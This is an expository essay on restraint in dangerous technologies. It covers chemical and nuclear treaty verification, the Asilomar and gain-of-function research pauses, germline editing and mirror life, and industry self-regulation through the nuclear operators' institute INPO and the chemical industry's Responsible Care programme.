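Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory to look for hidden weapons. The accused state can't refuse, and inspectors may give as little as 12 hours' notice. Only a vote by three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council, or 31 states, can block the inspection. No member has ever requested one, not even Britain after the Salisbury poisoning.

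A country that suspects another of cheating may do better to stay silent. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a country has a secret stock, and that an inspection would find it 40 percent of the time if it existed. If inspectors find nothing, outsiders should lower their estimate only to about 38 percent (0.3/0.8), but the accused country would present the result as proof of innocence. Naming the right building would make inspectors more likely to find the stock, but it may reveal the spy who told the accuser where to look.

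Governments also fear that a country they accuse will demand an inspection in return. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no such right.

No member has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so a cheat has little reason to expect one, though the threat may still discourage some cheating. Members have preferred to send OPCW teams when the victim's country asks for them, as Britain did. This works after an attack, but it doesn't find stockpiles that haven't been used.

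### A test ban without legal force

Countries test nuclear weapons mainly to develop new designs and confirm that they work. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal.

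Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests started in 1994 in a Geneva forum that works by consensus. Hall (2026) explains in *30 years later* that they ended in August 1996 without consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote and did so that September.

The nuclear test ban has not entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, any of which can block it. The Montreal Protocol could be brought into force by any large enough group of countries. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying the test ban, the chance that all of them would ratify it would be only about 10 percent. According to Kommersant, 35 have ratified it so far. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) lists the other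 holdouts as China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and now Russia, which withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position.

States have stopped testing anyway. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The later tests were all by states that had not signed: India and Pakistan in May 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017.

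The treaty organisation, the CTBTO, has also built most of its monitoring network, although the treaty has not entered into force. Kommersant reports that more than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities are ready. Seismic stations record ground vibrations. Explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other. Other stations detect low-frequency sound in the air and oceans, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases that can show whether an explosion was nuclear. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and has kept sending data since it withdrew its ratification.

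### The accusations against China and Russia

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said soon afterwards that these would not involve nuclear explosions. But in February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States was ready to match the secret low-yield tests it accused China and Russia of conducting. Tandon (2026) reports in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor, recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020, as evidence of a Chinese explosion in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation a lie.

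Geophysicists often estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion in hard rock, in thousands of tonnes of TNT, from its seismic magnitude *m*:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

By this formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. A big enough cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, which would raise the estimate to nearly 400 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, said that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test, but that it can observe only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The available evidence therefore isn't enough to determine whether China tested.

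Inspectors might be able to, but they have no right to visit a site until the treaty takes effect. In November 2026 about 250 experts practised such an inspection in the Namibian desert, looking for signs of an imaginary test (Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026)). The United States has also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

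Yeaw argued that if a nuclear state can learn something useful from tests too small for the network to detect, the treaty is a "fig leaf". His argument is partly circular, because the American refusal to ratify is one of the reasons there are no inspections. Daley describes the same quarrel during the Cold War, when opponents treated any conceivable way of muffling a test as reason enough to reject a ban, and supporters stressed how hard muffling would be. Even when scientists can estimate the smallest test a network will detect, governments have to decide whether smaller ones matter.

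In March a senior American official said the United States had still not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he didn't rule out underground explosions (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)). Russia says it will test only if another country does so first. In November its representative at the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, promised proportionate countermeasures and said it was too optimistic to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* (2026)). By then no government had announced a new test.

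Each side threatens to resume nuclear testing if the other does, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a false alarm could set off new tests. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball therefore proposes that nuclear states agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show compliance. These measures would not require ratification, so the US Senate could not block them.

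### Stigma or self-interest

Researchers disagree about why most states have refrained from using or testing these weapons. One group credits norms, or shared expectations about what states should not do. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas is neither uniquely cruel nor useless, so its special stigma must have come from politics. Diplomats banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them in a major war, and this marked gas as a forbidden weapon from the start. Nina Tannenwald similarly argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons as unacceptable, even against enemies that couldn't retaliate. Maas, who draws lessons from nuclear history for military AI, also concludes that building norms into institutions can slow the spread of weapons.

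Sceptics reply that states give up weapons they don't need or are afraid to use. Wind can blow gas back at the attacker, and troops with masks can survive it. A contagious disease is slower and even harder to control. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang found in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014) that states generally lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. Established nuclear powers can do without tests more easily than newcomers. The United States has data from more than 1,000 tests and China from about 45, so a general return to testing would probably help China more than the United States.

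Stigma and fear of retaliation both predict restraint in most cases. The two can be separated by looking at governments that faced the same stigma against two enemies but feared retaliation from only one. Japan used gas in China, which couldn't retaliate with gas, but not against the United States. Saddam Hussein used it against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, but not in 1991 against an American-led coalition that had protective equipment and was threatening severe retaliation. These comparisons favour the sceptics, who doubt that stigma explains the restraint.

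Syria's behaviour also fits their view. Assad's forces used gas when his army was short of troops, against people who mostly had no masks and no way to retaliate. But self-interest alone doesn't explain the foreign response. By August 2013 the war had already killed about 100,000 people, nearly all with conventional weapons, and the United States had not attacked. It threatened to do so over the use of sarin. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Reports of such attacks then became rare, although by then Assad had also retaken most of the areas where he had used gas. The stigma didn't stop Assad from using chemical weapons, but it led other governments to respond more harshly when he did.

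Iran is better evidence that a norm can restrain a government directly. It suffered Iraqi gas attacks for years and developed some chemical weapons of its own, yet researchers have found no firm evidence that it used them on any significant scale. Iran's leaders objected to the weapons on religious grounds. But its programme started late, so limited capability may explain part of the restraint.

Neither explanation accounts for the Soviet biological programme. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and had publicly committed itself to the ban, but it built the largest biological programme in history. Soviet planners didn't share the American judgment that biological weapons had low military value, and Nixon's decision had removed any danger that the United States would respond with biological weapons of its own. The norm led Soviet officials to hide the work even from much of their own government,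 but secrecy did nothing to reduce the danger. The norm may have helped to expose the programme, since both defectors later said that the work had troubled them, and without them it might have stayed hidden for longer.

India is a similar case for nuclear testing. It never signed the test ban, and a scientist involved in its 1998 tests later said that its hydrogen bomb had exploded with much less power than planned. India therefore has a military reason to test again, but it hasn't. Stigma may be part of the reason, but India would also risk losing the foreign reactors and fuel it gained access to in 2008, because American law would end nuclear cooperation if it tested.

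In the Syrian and Indian cases, the norm had force because an outside power was prepared to punish violations. The test ban is therefore more vulnerable than its record suggests. The United States led the sanctions against India and Pakistan in 1998 and pressed for those against North Korea, but it would find it hard to punish another country's test if it had resumed testing itself.

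## Pauses and limits on dangerous research

Scientists sometimes stop dangerous work before any government bans it. They can do this quickly and without a treaty, but the pause fails if even one capable laboratory ignores it.

### Why the most optimistic group decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that somebody may run a harmful experiment even when everyone wants only the common good. Suppose 20 groups could each run an experiment that would do more harm than good. Each group judges the risk independently and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the experiment is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With five groups it would be 23 percent, and with 100 it would be more than 99 percent. For the overall chance with 20 groups to be only 5 percent, each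 group's chance of error would have to be about 0.26 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares it with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which a group that is more willing to act than its peers gives weight to their judgment. It might discuss the experiment with them first, or accept a majority vote.

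*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against this principle of conformity, noting that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support it. Many advances began with someone who ignored the prevailing view. The objection is stronger for mistakes that people can correct than for the release of a contagious organism, which nobody can undo. Conformity can also go too far if any one party can block a decision, because the most pessimistic party then decides, as in the consensus talks on biological weapons.

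The calculation assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent and that each group can pay for its own work. If all 20 groups relied on the same three funders, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the experiment, the chance that it would happen would fall to 14 percent. Scientists are therefore much more likely to hold back from dangerous experiments when a few funders pay for the whole field.

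### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment.

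By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg, Boyer, Cohen and eight others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines. No law backed the moratorium, but laboratories appear to have respected it.

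About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, though the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within three years, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than scientists had feared. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

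Several conditions made this pause easier than most. Few laboratories had the skills, and most of those relied on a handful of public funders. The full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and scientists knew from the start that they would reconsider it at a meeting. A laboratory that obeyed lost little, because its rivals were waiting too and all of them could expect to resume. The people asking for restraint were the leading researchers in the field, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders.

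Critics complain that Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up its secret weapons programme, which laboratory safety rules could not prevent. Most participants were scientists deciding about their own work, and few people spoke for the public. In 1976, amid public concern, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra precautions. The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists at Asilomar agree in four days, but it left the wider questions to others.

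The guidelines have lasted for half a century, partly because NIH could loosen them without abandoning them. In August 2026, it proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would add natural disease-causing organisms, which the current rules leave out (NIH comparison, 2026). Like the current guidelines, it would apply only to institutions that receive NIH support.

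### American policy on enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people, and H5N1 has killed about half of people with confirmed infections. Supporters said such work would help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an accident or misuse.

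In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, and the researchers ended it themselves. As in 1974, the field was small and its leaders took part, but this time the experiments remained controversial after the pause. The American government has changed its policy on them five times since.

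| Date | Policy | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pauses new funding for work that makes influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Affects 21 projects, of which the NIH later exempts 10 |
| December 2017 | Ends the pause and sends the riskiest proposals to a federal panel | The panel examines three or four projects in about five years |
| May 2024 | Announces wider oversight, starting in May 2025 | Almost none, because an executive order overtakes it |
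| May 2025 | Suspends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | The NIH suspends more than 40 awards |
| July 2026 | Bans that funding and sends borderline projects to a new review body | The suspension continues until the new system is ready |

The 2014 pause covered experiments that would make these viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily between mammals through the air. It was to last until the government finished reviewing the risks and benefits, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reports that Kawaoka said he would start no new projects and would consult officials about those already under way. The review and the drafting of new rules took more than three years, so the pause lasted far longer than the one before Asilomar.

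The 2017 system allowed funding again but had a narrow scope. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send to the panel, and they sent very few. The NIH did not refer a grant under which scientists in Wuhan built hybrid bat coronaviruses, because it judged that the original viruses had not been shown to infect people. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, that grant became part of a bitter political dispute about where the virus came from. Few reviews could mean that few scientists proposed such dangerous work, but critics couldn't take reassurance from the number because the agencies chose the cases.

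The Biden administration's 2024 policy covered more pathogens and required researchers and their institutions to identify risky work earlier. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. NIH then stopped accepting grant applications for what the order defined as dangerous gain-of-function research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June NIH (2025) gave institutions until the end of the month to check all their funded work and said it would allow no exceptions for projects that met the definition.

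About half of the awards the NIH then suspended concerned tuberculosis, although the original argument had been about flu. Treatment Action Group (2025), an American group that campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Most used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. A senior NIH official listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

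The NIH and its critics disagree about why the list was so long. According to Treatment Action Group, the NIH official overruled experts who had considered nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. In a statement republished in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said its staff had been asked to list every project that might qualify and had wrongly shortened the list themselves. On either account, the order's definition seems to have been broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary research. There is better evidence about which research stopped than about whether stopping it made anyone safer.

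The U.S. government issued the permanent policy in July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and either seeks one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making an organism spread more easily, defeating a vaccine or useful drug, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Projects that only might produce one of these outcomes need a recommendation from an independent review body. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

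Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy for ruling out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and for recognising that no list can cover every dangerous experiment. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The penalties make a vague definition more harmful. Cautious scientists may drop many harmless projects, because a scientist who drops one loses only that project, while one who wrongly calls a project safe risks years without funding.

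Under the policy, agencies had to issue guidance by mid-November 2026 and finish most of the remaining steps by mid-January 2027. The suspension from 2025 stays in force until they do. According to the policy, stopping this research altogether would take a new law. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further action on private research as something for a working group to explore.

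American policy also can't stop laboratories that other governments fund. In 2013 a team in Harbin, China, reported making 127 hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. If several countries can do the work, a ban in one removes only some of the groups in the 20-group example. Because the executive branch wrote all five American policies, the next president could also replace the latest one as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

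### The first gene-edited babies

Human germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so a child and its descendants can inherit the change. At the end of 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. They set no date for reconsidering, and nobody was responsible for enforcing the statement worldwide.

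In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had simpler ways to keep a father from infecting his child. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had advised him against it, but none had made it public.

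By then many laboratories and fertility clinics could have edited an embryo, because the gene-editing tool CRISPR was cheap and easy to use. Almost all of them chose not to, but one man's decision to go ahead was enough to end the restraint. He also avoided the kind of control that helped in 1974, because a researcher using private or personal money doesn't need approval from the field's main funders.

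A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In March 2019, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself after giving public notice and holding a debate. Governments never adopted the plan, though many already had their own bans. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

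Punishment may have been more effective than the 2015 statement. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not get permission. But demand for embryo editing persists. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether it could be made safe. Three professional bodies called for a ten-year moratorium that year. The United States blocks clinical use mainly through a clause that Congress must renew each year in budget legislation.

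### Mirror life

Most of the molecules of life are either left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the first would probably be a bacterium.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror life. AAI (2025), an American association of immunologists, reports that they also published a 299-page technical analysis and asked funders not to support the work and scientists to pause it. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check, might not recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

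Scientists inferred the danger of mirror bacteria from known biology, and no safe experiment could fully confirm it. They called for further scrutiny of their findings but concluded that nobody should create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they were safe, according to JCVI, an American genetics institute. Some of these scientists had earlier hoped to make such organisms themselves. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four leaders of a large mirror-cell project funded by the US National Science Foundation.

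James Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) lists warnings that came before the one in 2024, including a 1992 letter in *Science* which suggested that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. The 2024 warning led to much more activity. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith represents, has supported or organised meetings in Paris, Manchester, Singapore and elsewhere. The meetings have started from different positions. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes one where more than 125 people discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than whether the work should ever happen.

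The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the official responses that followed in 2026. In March, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work on rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies can't fund it. No binding international ban exists, and the American restriction doesn't cover most privately funded work.

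Other funders' commitments are weaker than they first appear. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they won't support research to create mirror life. But RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* found that no major international non-governmental funder had yet adopted a formal policy. Public statements are easy to make, and a funder's next director can easily forget them.

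Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that made the halt to work on mirror organisms possible. The scientists agreed that they could not contain the harm, there were few of them, and the field's pioneers were willing to give up their own work. Companies had not invested in mirror organisms, and no government was relying on creating one first to stay competitive. The article contrasts this with artificial intelligence, where calls for a similar halt failed. It claims that all five conditions were necessary, but a single case can't show that.

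It is also too early to call the restraint a success. The scientists estimated in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet been able to build it and chosen not to. One critic, the biophysicist Louis Nemzer, called the warning "a costless way of appearing tough on biosafety" in comments collected by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering. Having little to give up is also a good reason to act early, because scientists find it easier to abandon a goal before they have built careers on it and before investors expect a return.

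The difficult decisions are about the steps towards a mirror organism. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one "right-handed" protein building block. Research on synthetic cells could also bring mirror life closer without aiming at it. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that a cell-like system they had assembled from non-living chemicals could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which of this research to restrict.

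Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is harder than the wide agreement against it suggests. As the necessary methods spread, more groups will be able to attempt it, which will worsen the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one group goes ahead even though most others think it shouldn't. A pause that holds among today's few specialists may therefore need a law or control over key materials to last once more groups can do the work.

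### How often people give up valuable technologies

These cases are all from biology. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has looked more widely for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but didn't. Her candidates include nuclear power and genetically modified crops in some countries, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* concentrates on cases where people gave up a large benefit because of ethical concerns, risks to others, or risks that the decision-makers didn't believe in.

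The examples show that restraint happens, but not how often. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of restraint, rather than by listing tempting technologies and counting the ones people gave up. Fifty good cases would make restraint common among 100 such technologies but rare among 5,000.

The largest benefit in the collection comes from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That estimate may exaggerate the temptation, because the benefit would be spread across the world while the country that acted would face blame for any drought or flood that followed. Most of the gain also lies in the future, so governments could still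 change their minds and pursue it.

Many other examples are open to similar objections. Nuclear explosions were a poor way to dig canals because they left radioactive contamination, so little was lost by giving them up. Other technologies arrived late. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines or study a disease. Britain began the first such trial for COVID-19 in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethical caution delayed these trials but did not prevent them, although in a pandemic a year's delay can remove most of the benefit.

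Nuclear power is a stronger example, because some countries gave up working reactors that produced valuable electricity. Germany closed its last three in April 2023, but it could buy energy elsewhere, and France gained no power over it by keeping its own reactors. Even so, a change in prices or government can reverse this kind of restraint. Belgium voted in 2003 to phase out nuclear power and repealed that law in 2025.

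A technology is probably also harder to restrain when its rewards come quickly. A nuclear plant takes many years to build and longer to repay its cost, which gives opponents time to organise. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that AI is harder to restrain because a company can train and deploy a system within a year and might break even a few years later. Geoengineering would cool the planet quickly and fairly cheaply, so a government facing a severe heatwave might find it much more tempting than any government has so far.

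## Industry self-regulation and company safety promises

The scientists who warned against mirror life had no industrial plants to keep running and almost no investors to answer to. Companies have both, so after an alarming accident they rarely give up the technology and more often promise to regulate themselves.

An industry can gain a lot from a safety promise even though each member gains by breaking it. Suppose 50 companies can each spend $2 million a year on a precaution that lowers their yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company responsible $100 million and, because the public would blame the whole industry, would cost each of the other 49 companies $20 million. Each company's precaution is worth $10.8 million a year to the industry but only $1 million to the company that pays for it, so a company that skips it is $1 million a year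 better off on average.

A penalty can change this. If inspectors would catch one in four companies that skipped the precaution, the penalty has to be more than $4 million. If they would catch only one in twenty, it has to be more than $20 million.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident at any plant could have ruined all the utilities.

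As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took up to two more weeks to write and review its report. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

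INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met the utilities' chief executives in private and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, which probably made utilities more open with inspectors but prevented outsiders from checking how strict the grading was.

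The utilities' shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged less for sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to convince the insurer that it had an equally good substitute or risk losing its cover, and by 2010 none had tried.

People disagree about why the system works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the involvement of chief executives and the private peer reviews, not federal authority or fines. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal units.

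The best-known test of INPO's power suggests that federal authority mattered too. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but more than two years of this peer pressure didn't produce a response that satisfied it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

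American reactors have become more reliable since INPO began work. A typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules and owners earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

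The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than the fall in shutdowns. About 100 reactors have run for 40 years, a total of about 4,000 reactor-years. Even if meltdowns happened on average once every 2,000 reactor-years, there would be a 14 percent chance of none in that time. There has also been at least one near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection.

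The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now has to persuade companies with no experience of the Three Mile Island accident to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that, as of April, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would oversee small commercial reactors.

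Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer plant inspections as part of changes the White House had ordered. Its chair, Ho Nieh, defended the plan by citing the industry's own safety culture. The government would rely on INPO just as new companies were waiting for the government before deciding whether to join INPO, so government and industry oversight could weaken together. Insurers may prevent this, because they refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

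### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry also set up its scheme after a disaster. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for its roughly 180 members.

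Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could satisfy that rule by using less office paper. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, although it had not done so by 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far rival companies could punish one another.

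*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories have had to file since 1987. The data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies.

The study adjusted for how toxic the emissions were and for each plant's size and line of business. It divided the weight of each chemical emitted by the smallest spill of that chemical that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The study then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

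Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but once the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked mainly on non-members, by drawing attention to them.

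The finding that members did worse is less certain than people often assume. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, however, so that test had little data for detecting a difference. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement.

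Later studies examine pollution and accidents separately. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for dirtier companies choosing to join Responsible Care. One of their methods used companies' membership in the industry association before the program existed. They concluded that members' plants produced 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

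The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

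Companies may have taken accidents more seriously because an explosion damages their own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions do them little harm. If so, Responsible Care worked best where members already had the strongest reasons to be careful.

### Why outside auditors weren't enough

In 2002 the association overhauled Responsible Care. Members had previously assessed themselves, although Quality Digest reports that more than 60 percent had also taken part in a voluntary peer review. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

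In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King argues that successful self-regulation schemes use pressure from governments or campaign groups, and often have third parties check compliance. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped to improve Responsible Care.

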